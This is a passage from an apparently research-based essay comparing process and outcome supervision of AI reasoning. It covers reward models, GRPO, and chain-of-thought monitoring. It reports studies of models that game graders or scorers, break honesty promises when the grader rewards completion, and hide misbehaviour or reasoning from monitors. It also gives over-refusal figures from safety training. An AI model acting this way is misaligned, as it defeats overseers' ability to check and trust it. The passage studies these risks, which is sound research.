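$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big[\,y_t \log p_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-p_t)\,\big]$$

which is large when the model is confident and wrong. Uesato and colleagues trained their outcome reward model in nearly the same way, but gave every step in a solution the same label, according to whether the final answer was right. If nine sound steps precede a fatal tenth, all ten count as failures, and the model has to learn from many other solutions which kind of step was to blame.

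A supervisor who wants to rank whole solutions has to turn the step scores into a single number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them:

$$\mathrm{score}(s) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p_t$$

If each $p_t$ is the probability that step $t$ is correct given that the earlier steps are, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. This product tends to favour short solutions. Forty steps that each score 0.98 give about 0.45, slightly less than the 0.46 from four such steps and one doubtful step at 0.5. Using the lowest step score instead would rank the long solution far higher, at 0.98 against 0.5. Lightman and colleagues tried both methods and found little difference between them on their problems. The scores that Uesato and colleagues used don't need to be multiplied, because each label already covers all the steps so far.

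Lightman and colleagues tested the two kinds of reward model on 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems much harder than grade-school ones. A language model wrote 1,860 solutions to each problem, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. The process reward model selected a solution with the correct answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) reports that the gap between the reward models widened as the number of solutions grew. A larger pool contains more wrong solutions that look convincing, so it is a harder test of a reward model.

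The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, so this comparison is imperfect. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller comparison on identical solutions, using their large process reward model in place of human labellers, and step labels still gave better results.

OpenAI describes the result as a negative alignment tax. An alignment tax is the performance developers give up for a safer method, and here the safer method, which rewards reasoning that people endorse, also performed better. The company added that nobody knew how far the result would extend beyond mathematics.

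### Checking claims against the facts

A process reward model is a language model trained to judge, so a model trained with it can learn to exploit its mistakes. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes this objection and proposes having a program check each step against fixed rules. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea, verifiable process supervision, to chess in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*.

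They first fine-tuned models on 10,000 artificial analyses of chess positions, all in the same format. Each analysis considers three candidate moves and states what each captures, how play would probably continue and how likely the player would be to win. It ends by naming the best move. Because every claim appears in a predictable place, a simple program can extract it and compare it with the rules of chess or the output of Stockfish, a strong chess engine. The models then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

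$$R = R_{\text{form}} + R_{\text{acc}} + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k r_k$$

where $R_{\text{form}}$ rewards the correct format, $R_{\text{acc}}$ rewards a good final move, and $\lambda$ sets how much the reasoning counts. Each $r_k$ is a score from 0 to 1 for one kind of claim, with partial credit for numbers that are nearly right. The weights $w_k$ shift during training towards the claims that the model still gets wrong:

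$$w_k \propto \exp\!\big((1-\mu_k)/T\big)$$

Here $\mu_k$ is a running average of the model's score on claim $k$, and $T$ controls how sharply the weights differ. A minimum weight keeps the model from neglecting what it has already learned.

The table compares models that learned only the format, models that then trained on the final move alone, and models that also trained on their claims. Win-rate error is the average gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the model's stated chance of winning and the engine's figure. Consistency is the share of positions in which the model recommends the move rated highest in its own analysis.

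| Model and training | Best move found | Win-rate error | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, format only | 21.2% | 0.310 | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, final move | 53.4% | 0.452 | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, move and claims | 53.6% | 0.218 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, format only | 21.5% | 0.346 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, final move | 54.1% | 0.732 | 31.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, move and claims | 54.5% | 0.286 | 98.5% |

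After training on the final move alone, the Llama-based model contradicted its own analysis in nearly 70% of positions. The Qwen model increasingly repeated the same candidate move instead of comparing several. Rewarding the claims reversed both problems but hardly changed how often the models found the best move.

Kim and colleagues tested a very small model on grade-school mathematics and found, as Uesato and colleagues had, that supervising the steps mainly improved the reasoning. Adding rewards for the steps raised the share of correct arithmetic claims from 65.8% to 90.5%, while accuracy stayed at about 76%.

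The method needs a reliable source of truth for every claim and a format the developer can set in advance. High consistency also doesn't prove that the written analysis led to the move, since a model could pick a move first and then write win rates to match.

### Judges that are right for the wrong reasons

Most tasks have no equivalent of a chess engine, so developers often use a language model as the judge. They usually check whether the judge prefers the same response as a human expert, which is itself outcome supervision. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also examined the judge's reasons for its preference.

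Rationale consistency is the average share of experts' reasons that a model also gives when it judges the same pairs of responses. To measure it, researchers had GPT-5 split the experts' explanations of their verdicts into separate points. Each model under test then gave its own verdict and a list of reasons, and another model matched each reason with no more than one of the experts' points, and each point with no more than one reason. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini agreed with the experts' verdicts about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

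In one comparison, a user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. Both models correctly chose the second response. The larger model's reasoning cited the first response's failure to keep to the limit or name the product. The smaller model's reasoning cited the second response's emoji and its heading, "Under 100 Characters", without checking the length. The best of the 19 models tested recovered only about 40% of the experts' points.

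Wang and colleagues call such judges deceptively aligned, although other researchers usually reserve that term for a model that behaves well in training to pursue different goals later. The results of these experiments don't require an intention to deceive, since a judge rewarded only for its verdict has no incentive to do the slow work of checking.

They trained two Qwen models as judges with the reward

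$$R = R_{\text{rationale}} \times R_{\text{outcome}}$$

where $R_{\text{outcome}}$ is 1 for the right verdict and 0 otherwise, and $R_{\text{rationale}}$ is higher when the model lists more of the experts' reasons and puts them first. Multiplication means that neither a lucky verdict nor good reasons for the wrong verdict earn anything. Compared with training on verdicts alone, average accuracy on two benchmarks rose from 76.8% to 82.9% for the smaller model and from 80.3% to 84.6% for the larger.

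Training on verdicts alone lowered rationale consistency from 25.1% to 21.1%, while the combined reward raised it to 37.2%. On creative writing, which the training data did not cover, the combined reward raised it only from 23.9% to 25.3%. Verdict-only training also made the judge more likely to praise one response without comparing it with the other. The share of reasons with this flaw rose from 17.8% to 62.0%, but fell to 0.05% under the combined reward.

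The judge model needed feedback on both its reasons and its verdicts. When it was rewarded only for its reasons, it learned to give verdicts that contradicted them. This is evidence against dropping feedback on outcomes altogether, which a strict reading of Ought's title would suggest.

### Scoring a trace as a whole

In tasks such as giving advice or writing an email, few steps are correct or incorrect by themselves. The reasoning is good if, as a whole, it takes account of what the user wants. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores the entire chain of thought against a checklist. For each training question, GPT-4o compares a preferred response with a rejected one and lists the considerations that made the preferred one better. A judge model then rates how well a new chain of thought addresses each item.

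Checklist scores tend to rise with the quality of the answer, with correlations of about 0.46 to 0.50, so adding them directly would partly reward the same thing twice. Liu and colleagues reward only the surplus:

$$r^{\text{sur}} = \max\big(0,\; r^{\text{chk}} - \alpha\, r^{\text{out}}\big)$$

where $r^{\text{chk}}$ is the checklist reward, $r^{\text{out}}$ is the reward for the final answer, and $\alpha$ is a running average of the ratio between them. For example, if $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the answer earns 0.8, a checklist reward of 0.6 brings a surplus of 0.2, and one of 0.4 brings none.

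They trained five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with and without this bonus, and GPT-4.1 compared their answers on three sets of 80 to 200 questions. The models with the bonus won more often than they lost, by an average of 7.7 to 10.9 percentage points. Adding the checklist score without the subtraction worked less well for every model. The bonus made the reasoning longer but had little effect on the length of the answers, so the judge was probably not just rewarding longer answers.

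Training on a trace score applies the same reward to every token, so the score doesn't identify which step was wrong. But the supervisor doesn't have to divide the reasoning into steps or decide whether each one is correct. Scoring the whole trace also suits decisions with noisy results. In financial markets, a careless trade can make money by luck, so *Trade-R1* (2026) checks whether the reasoning draws on the retrieved evidence and agrees with the model's decision.

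Safety training also raises the question of whether good reasoning leads to a good response. Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safe in Its Own Words*, using models that reason about images and text. They had LLaVA-CoT write its own training examples for harmful requests. The model drafted its reasoning, revised it with guidance about the harm involved, and then wrote a response with separate guidance about the decision. They fine-tuned the model on these examples and compared the results with those from examples produced in simpler ways. The attack success rates below are averages over two jailbreak benchmarks, and over-refusal is the share of harmless requests the model declined in a third benchmark.

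| Training examples | Attack success rate | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 58.1% | 45.1% |
| Model's own, without guidance | 51.4% | 48.5% |
| With a general safety instruction | 40.5% | 54.0% |
| With guidance on the reasoning | 29.9% | 53.6% |
| With guidance on reasoning and response | 1.7% | 57.5% |
| Written by a stronger model | 2.8% | 82.0% |

With guidance on the reasoning alone, nearly a third of attacks still succeeded. This complicates Ghosal and colleagues' finding that correcting the first few unsafe steps usually keeps the rest safe. They intervened at run time, whereas Yousaf and colleagues changed what the model learned, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But a developer who trains a model on safe reasoning can't assume its responses will be safe.

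The lower over-refusal came from training the model on its own words. The model trained on a stronger model's examples refused to say whether "Shoot!!" was a safe caption for a picture of a basketball game. The best version still declined more than half of the harmless requests, but this benchmark consists of borderline cases, and the original model declined 45.1% of them.

### Labels, steps and the limits of supervisors

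Labelling steps takes skilled people a long time, and they disagree. Uesato and colleagues discarded about 20% of their data because of unreliable annotators and ambiguous problems, which left 1,560 solutions. Lightman and colleagues mainly showed their labellers wrong solutions that the current reward model rated highly, and estimated that this made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

Other researchers have replaced the labellers with automated scoring. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes the common method, which a system called Math-Shepherd introduced. A model continues several times from each step, and the step's score is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. The 2024 paper on automated process supervision used a more efficient version to produce 1.5 million labels. This score is the same quantity $V$ that Sun and colleagues estimated for openings, measured at every step. It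 measures how promising a step is rather than whether it is correct, so a wrong step that the model usually repairs would get a good score. The method also requires a known answer, so it can't be used for the tasks for which Ought most wanted process supervision.

Proof checkers avoid that problem in mathematics. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes step labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a verifier for proofs written in ordinary language. Developers can also use step scores more sparingly. *VeriGate* (2026) uses a process reward model only when every attempt at a problem fails, because checking the answers then gives the model nothing to learn from.

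Defining a correct step is difficult. Uesato and colleagues treated each line as a step and defined a major mistake as a step that states something false or that the model would have to undo to reach the solution. According to *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), earlier research had no formal definition of step correctness. The paper proposes two axioms: a solution whose steps are all correct has the right answer, and a solution with any incorrect step has the wrong one. The second axiom rules out solutions that reach the right answer despite a mistake, whether by luck, as in the cases Uesato and colleagues counted, or by recovering from it.

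The problem is worse with agents. An action such as opening a particular file is neither true nor false, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that developers usually have to estimate the value of such an action from the eventual outcome. In those cases, step-level feedback again depends on outcomes.

Supervisors also have to understand the steps they judge. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that process reward models available at the time did poorly on problems harder than those in the two standard training sets. General language models prompted to criticise each step did better. A proof checker can verify even a step that no person would have thought of, but it works only on statements that someone has translated into formal language. Uesato and colleagues suggest that, for other tasks, people could judge steps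 with help from AI, for example by having models argue opposing sides.

Where such help is not enough, a good measure of results has a clear advantage. A developer can reward a chip design for low power consumption and small area without knowing why it works, but would need an expert who understands the design to judge its steps.

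## The case for judging results and leaving the reasoning alone

In mathematics and programming, as in chip design, a computer can check an answer in moments, however the model reached it. A developer might reward such results and leave the reasoning alone for two separate reasons. First, automatic checks are cheap and hard to fool, whereas judging steps takes skilled people or a second model that makes mistakes. Second, overseers can learn more about what the model is doing from reasoning that nobody has trained to look good. A developer with a free and perfect step checker would lose the first reason but might still keep the reasoning out of the reward, to preserve it as evidence.

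### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

For its reasoning models, DeepSeek-AI used a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which judges each attempt at a question against the model's other attempts at it. As *DeepSeek-R1* describes, the model writes 16 outputs per question. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and gives output $i$ a reward $r_i$. The advantage of that output is

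$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If 4 of the 16 outputs are right, each of them has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success counts for more. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, no output differs from the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

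Training then makes outputs with positive advantages more probable and the others less so. Let $\rho_i$ be the probability of output $i$ under the updated model, divided by its probability under the version that wrote it. For each question, training maximises

$$\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

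The clip function replaces any $\rho_i$ outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearest end of the range. The model therefore gains nothing by pushing $\rho_i$ above that range for a good output or below it for a bad one. The last term, with weight $\beta$, penalizes the model for moving away from a reference version of itself.

Training assigns one advantage to the whole output, so it reinforces a wrong step in a successful attempt as much as the right ones. It favours good steps only because they lead to correct answers more often over many questions, so it needs a great many attempts. DeepSeek-AI's first reasoning model generated 512 outputs in each of 10,400 training steps, or more than five million outputs. By comparison, Lightman and colleagues had people label 800,000 individual reasoning steps.

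### Why DeepSeek-AI gave up process reward models

DeepSeek-AI tried process reward models early in the project and dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, gives the company's reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Using a model to score the steps also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in which the model being trained learns to exploit the scorer's mistakes. The developer then has to keep retraining the scorer, which takes computing power and complicates the work.

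The objection about reward hacking applies to any learned judge. DeepSeek-AI also avoided learned outcome reward models on reasoning tasks for this reason. The objection doesn't apply to the chess experiment by Kim and colleagues, who used a program to check each claim. But their method needs a fixed format, which general reasoning doesn't have.

DeepSeek-AI couldn't avoid learned judges, because no program can check whether writing is helpful. It used learned preference rewards for only the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of training, because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. The company also wanted to leave the reasoning alone because it suspected that reasoning patterns defined by people would keep a model from discovering better ones.

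Rewarding only results has held up well on checkable tasks. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) quotes a researcher calling the model "quite influential". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that known answers make process reward models unnecessary in mathematics and coding, but that rewarding only results may not be enough for subjective tasks such as creative writing. According to Nature Asia (2025), DeepSeek-AI's researchers concluded that future work should improve the reward process to make both reasoning and results reliable.

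*The Hitchhiker's Guide* also claims that a model wouldn't have learned to correct itself if each step had been rewarded separately. That is plausible for labels like those of Uesato and colleagues, which give no credit for recovering from a mistake. But other methods score a step by how often the model succeeds when it continues from there, and the claim is less plausible for them because a well-timed "wait" would raise the score.

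Rewarding results can teach a model to abandon a poor start, but only if the model already does so occasionally. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tests this with models that first learned from records of a game. In the game, a familiar key usually works, but switching to a hammer is sometimes better. When 1 in 23 decisions in the records was a switch, models learned to switch in 9 of 10 training runs with small groups of attempts. Reinforcement learning then closed 83% of the gap between the models' play and the best possible play. When switches were too rare in the records, reinforcement learning strengthened the habit of using the key and made the models play worse than before.

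The models didn't have to try the hammer in every situation. In one run, the probability of switching under a particular rule rose by 93 percentage points even though the model had never tried the hammer under that rule in training. A developer may therefore not need to label the moments when a model should reconsider, if the model's earlier training contained enough examples of reconsidering.

### Reading the reasoning without rewarding it

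A chain of thought can reveal cheating or a misunderstanding only if the model writes about it. Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that penalising a model for bad intentions in its reasoning can remove the signs of misbehaviour from the text while the misbehaviour continues.

Overseers can still read the reasoning under this approach, as long as they don't reward the model for it. A monitor that reads a chain of thought and blocks a dangerous action doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model learns nothing from the verdict. The same goes for SafeThink, which corrects reasoning at run time, and for a process reward model that only picks among finished solutions. Once the verdict enters the reward, however, the model learns what kind of reasoning passes. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the ability to monitor reasoning as an important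 part of OpenAI's safety strategy, so the company has a reason to protect that ability during training.

A developer who means to judge only results can easily end up judging the reasoning too. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways to lose readable evidence, including accidents in which the grader of the final answer also sees the chain of thought. Fine-tuning a model only on transcripts that satisfied a monitor also selects for reasoning that satisfies monitors, even without a reward.

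Rewarding only results can also change how the model reasons because, as the same paper points out, a single model writes both the chain of thought and the answer. The paper's experiments use rewards that differ from what the developer wants, and it finds that these too can make the reasoning less informative.

DeepSeek-AI followed this principle in part. It applied the helpfulness reward only to the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, but its harmlessness reward covered the reasoning too. If Baker and colleagues' finding carries over, finding no harmful intentions in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning is weaker evidence that the model has none.

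The company also rewarded the model for reasoning in one language, because its first model had mixed English and Chinese. The reward was the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. It made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance. It gave the model little reason to hide anything, since it depended on the language of the reasoning and not its content.

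Without such pressure, reasoning can become hard to read. *人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026) reports an interview with Bronson Schoen, who reads the reasoning of frontier models at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. Schoen found that some words, such as "craft", "vantage" and "illusions", became far more common during training than they are in ordinary English. By his estimate, they had roughly their normal meaning a third of the time and an unclear one otherwise. He attributes this to the lack of pressure to write standard English. Developers who want to use the reasoning as evidence may therefore have to reward readability while leaving the content alone.

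### Models that learn to please the grader

An automated process, the grader, scores a model's outputs. The model can earn rewards by doing what its developers want, or by working out what the grader checks for and producing that. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, both kinds of model produce the same results, so a supervisor who looks only at results can't tell them apart. They may behave very differently when the grader makes mistakes or when their outputs aren't graded.

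In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about their graders. They fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles, memos and academic papers. One copy read that the grader preferred a certain style of Python code and that users preferred the alternative, while the other read the reverse. The documents described what people and graders wanted but not how AI models behave, so the models had no behaviour to imitate.

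Both copies then did the same programming tasks. Let $u$ be the share of solutions with a given feature from the copy told that the grader wants it and the other party doesn't, and let $v$ be the share from the copy told the reverse. The measure is

$$\Delta = \log\frac{u}{1-u} - \log\frac{v}{1-v}$$

The logarithms keep the measure sensitive when a feature is very common or very rare. A positive value means the model sides with the grader. The design needs an opposing party because in early trials, when the documents described only one party's wishes, models assumed the others would agree. For example, a model that Højmark and colleagues had trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a coding style after reading that European law required it.

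To check the method, they trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trying to please. They then applied it to checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the later checkpoints favored the grader more strongly, but their preferences between the other parties changed little.

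Another test forced the model to choose between keeping a promise to be honest with a supervisor and completing its task. One copy received documents in which the grader rewarded completion while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy received documents with these preferences reversed. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward completion | Grader said to reward honesty |
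|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was either the most or the least honest, depending on which behaviour it expected the grader to reward. An entry-point supervisor who read only the model's opening promise would therefore have learned very little about whether the model would keep it. Good test results are also weaker evidence than they seem if the model behaves well because it expects the test to reward good behaviour.

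Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. A developer whose outcome checks have loopholes may thus teach a model to aim at passing the checks in general.

The finding may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, which has public versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is a different model with different training, so this limits how far the o3 result generalises but does not overturn it.

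### Why more training might make this worse

The mathematics of selection offers one explanation for the trend in o3. Suppose that an update multiplies the probability of each possible output by a factor $w$, which is larger for outputs with higher rewards. Let $z$ be 1 if an output shows some trait, such as reasoning about the grader, and 0 if it doesn't. The share of outputs with the trait then changes by

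$$\Delta \bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z)$$

where the covariance is positive when the trait and high rewards tend to occur together. For example, if half the outputs show the trait, and training multiplies their probability by 1.2 and that of the others by 0.8, the share rises from 50% to 60%. The trait doesn't have to cause the success. It only has to accompany it.

This is a simple case of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation by training a model with GRPO on grade-school mathematics and tracking features of its internal activations. The equation accurately accounted for the changes in these features. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction of its change but not with the size.

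In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues developed Trait Selection Decomposition, a related framework that measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They predict that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training will favour strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Training can reinforce a habit of guessing what the grader wants on every kind of problem, but it reinforces a trick for one kind of coding problem only on problems of that kind.

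*Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to reach a similar hypothesis, that sufficiently varied training makes reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare. But honest skills transfer too. A reader commenting on *Physics of RL* gives the example of arithmetic, which is useful in many environments and has nothing to do with pleasing a grader. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also says it is far from certain that such motives will arise, and suggests that some training techniques could make well-intentioned models score nearly as well as models with those motives.

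Rewarding steps wouldn't remove the problem, since a model can learn to please a grader of steps as easily as a grader of answers. It might also make the problem harder to notice, because a model trained to make its reasoning look good could more often act for the grader without mentioning it. In Højmark and colleagues' tests of reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in their reasoning in 30% to 32% of transcripts, and took final actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%. Reading the reasoning would have caught many of these cases, but in at least 7% of transcripts the model acted for the grader without mentioning it.

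### Reasoning that never appears in the text

The argument from evidence depends on models needing to write their reasoning down, which they need to do less and less. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some properties that monitoring relies on are weakening faster than AISI expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI tested how difficult a maths problem models could solve without writing out any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

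OpenAI's own tests support the same conclusion. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the company's safety documentation, which says that Astra's chains of thought contain less incriminating information about misbehaviour than those of earlier models.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* found that the ability to reason without writing improves with pretraining. Keeping the reasoning out of the reward avoids giving a model an incentive to hide its thinking, but that isn't enough to preserve the evidence, because models with better pretraining will need to write down less of their reasoning.

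When a model's written reasoning leaves out some of its work, supervising either the start or the whole of that reasoning becomes less effective. An opening that states a plan may omit work the model has already done, and reading every later step won't reveal that work if the model never writes it down. Step-level rewards apply only to written steps, so they may improve the written account more than the thinking behind it. Checking the final answer works as well as before, but a developer who relies on that check loses the easiest way to find out whether the model solved the problem or found a way to satisfy the check.

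For now, the loss is greatest on short problems. A model that can do, without writing anything down, mathematics that would take a student 40 minutes still has to write out much of its reasoning on a task that would take a person several days. Some of that reasoning will come long after the start, as the model meets difficulties it could not have planned for.

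## How far influence and information travel along a chain of steps

The longer a model keeps working after its opening, the more chances it has to abandon a good start or repair a bad one. The start's influence on the end result depends on how often each happens. This influence can be calculated exactly for a chain with only two states. The probabilities used here are illustrative and don't come from any real model.

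### A chain that can leave its course and return

Suppose that after each step the reasoning is either on course or off course. Reasoning that is on course leaves it at the next step with probability $d$, and reasoning that is off course returns with probability $r$. If $p_t$ is the probability of being on course after $t$ steps, then

$$p_{t+1} = (1-d)\,p_t + r\,(1-p_t) = r + (1-d-r)\,p_t$$

A good start means $p_0 = 1$ and a bad start means $p_0 = 0$, so the gap between them begins at 1. Every step multiplies the gap by $1-d-r$, and after $T$ steps it is $(1-d-r)^T$. Reasoning that started well is then on course with probability

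$$\frac{r}{d+r} + \frac{d}{d+r}\,(1-d-r)^T$$

The first fraction is the long-run probability of being on course, which is the same for every start. The other term is the remaining advantage of starting well. The table shows three cases for 100 steps.

| Chance of leaving, $d$ | Chance of returning, $r$ | On course after a good start | On course after a bad start | Steps for the gap to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
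| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.01 | about 3,500 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.37 | 0 | about 69 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.90 | about 7 |

When good openings rarely lead to failure and bad ones rarely lead to success, the outcome depends almost entirely on the opening. If each happens 1% of the time and a model writes good and bad openings equally often, a supervisor who ensures a good opening every time raises the success rate from 50% to 99%.

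If a chain of reasoning has a 1% chance of leaving the good path at each step and cannot return, a good start is necessary but usually not enough. Ensuring a good start raises the success rate only from 18% to 37%. A supervisor who also halved the chance of leaving would raise it to 61%.

If the reasoning has the same 1% chance of leaving but a 9% chance of returning, both starts end near 90%, so choosing the opening achieves nothing. Either halving the chance of leaving or doubling the chance of returning would raise the figure to about 95%.

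These figures count reasoning that is on course at step 100, even if it strayed earlier. That is usually the right test for the answer to a mathematics problem. But an agent that deletes a customer's files at step 40 doesn't restore them by returning to its task at step 50. The probability of staying on course for all 100 steps is $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37, even in the last case, where recovery raises the success rate at step 100 to 90%.

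Also, the chain's next step depends only on whether it is on course now. A language model conditions each token on all the earlier text, so a bad opening could influence later steps for much longer than it would in the chain.

### What a result reveals about an early step

As the influence of an early step fades, the final result carries less information about that step. The number of attempts needed to detect a difference between two success rates is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so a developer needs about four times as many attempts each time the difference halves.

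Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, develops this into a general limit for factory lines and AI reasoning alike. The question is how many final results someone needs in order to tell whether step $t$ was good or bad, when all later steps work the same way in both cases. Let $P(z)$ and $Q(z)$ be the probabilities that the work is in condition $z$ just after a good step and just after a bad one. The strength of the signal at that point is

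$$S = \sum_z \frac{\big(P(z)-Q(z)\big)^2}{Q(z)}$$

Later steps weaken the signal because work of different quality can end up in the same condition. The contraction rate $\eta$ is the largest share of the signal that can survive one step, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). In the two-state chain with equal chances $d$ of leaving and returning, $\eta = (1-2d)^2$, the square of the factor by which the gap shrinks at each step.

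With $T-t$ steps remaining, at most $\eta^{T-t}S$ of the signal reaches the result. The number of results $n$ must then satisfy

$$n \ge \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{\eta^{\,T-t}\,S}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed probability of condemning a good step plus that of passing a bad one. For a fixed number of results, the inequality sets a greatest distance over which they can reveal anything reliable about a step. Emadi calls this distance the critical horizon. It is roughly

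$$\frac{\ln(nS)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

One example is a semiconductor line with 50 stages, 10,000 test wafers and a signal strength of 0.2. The numerator is $\ln 2000$, or about 7.6. At a contraction rate of 0.85, the horizon is about 47 stages, so final tests can't reliably expose faults in the first few stages. At 0.90, the horizon is about 72 stages, which is longer than the line, so the limit no longer rules out relying on final tests alone.

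At a rate of 0.85, doubling the number of wafers extends the horizon by only about four stages. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the inequality requires about 13,700 wafers to judge a stage 50 steps from the end, and about 46 million to judge one 100 steps away.

A step near the horizon has almost no effect on the result. With 10,000 wafers, taking a good step there instead of a bad one changes the final success rate by at most about half a percentage point. A developer who cares only about results therefore loses little by failing to judge one such step. The loss is greater when many small effects add up, or when the step itself matters, as with a false claim or an unauthorised action.

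Emadi uses the limit to explain a known failure in training. Networks trained on final results to predict whether an unfinished solution will succeed often give nearly the same prediction for every early step. If the results contain almost no information about those steps, the best prediction the networks can make is nearly constant.

### Where to put the checkpoints

A checkpoint shortens the distance the signal has to travel, because a supervisor can judge each step by the next check instead of the final result. In the semiconductor example, one inspection after stage 25 reduces the minimum number of wafers from about 13,700 to about 235. At Emadi's prices of $10 per final test and $50 per inspection, the study would cost at least $14,000 with the inspection and at least $137,000 without it.

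When every step loses signal at the same rate, the hardest step to judge is the one farthest from its next check. Emadi proves that even spacing is best for that step. With $m$ evenly spaced checks in a chain of $T$ steps, the longest stretch is $T/(m+1)$ steps, rounded up. In a simulated chain of 20 steps, checks after steps 5, 10 and 15 gave a worst-case error of 0.41. Putting them after steps 2, 4 and 6 gave 0.77, as did bunching them near the end.

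The early schedule resembles entry-point supervision. It lets the supervisor judge the opening very well, but leaves 14 steps between the last check and the result. Even spacing is better only if the supervisor cares equally about every step. If the opening had far more influence than the rest, as in the first case of the two-state chain, a supervisor might reasonably accept that 14-step gap.

Checkpoints should be spaced unevenly when steps lose signal at different rates. Emadi's rule is to place each checkpoint as late as possible while keeping the accumulated loss within what the available data can support. In an example with 50 contacts between a company and a customer, each of the first 11 contacts keeps at most 60% of the signal and each later one keeps 95%, so a single check after the sixteenth contact is enough. For reasoning, the same rule would put checks close together where the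 model explores many alternatives and farther apart where it carries out a settled plan.

The number of checks has to grow almost in proportion to the chain's length, $T$. For the amount of data to grow no faster than some fixed power of $T$, the number of checks has to grow at least as fast as $T/\log T$. All this assumes that the checks are accurate. A process reward model that makes mistakes also loses some of the signal, so its checks have to be closer together.

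### Recovering step scores from totals

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) seem to contradict Emadi's conclusion. They prove that the data needed to learn from results exceeds the data needed to learn from step rewards by at most a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps.

Their learner has a fixed set of recorded attempts, each with one total reward that is the sum of hidden step rewards. It looks for a rule for scoring steps whose scores add up as closely as possible to the recorded totals. It then fills in the missing step rewards with that rule and hands the data to any method designed for step-level feedback. If $J(\pi)$ is the true average reward of a strategy $\pi$ and $\hat J(\pi)$ is the estimate from the learned scores, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

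$$|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim T^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

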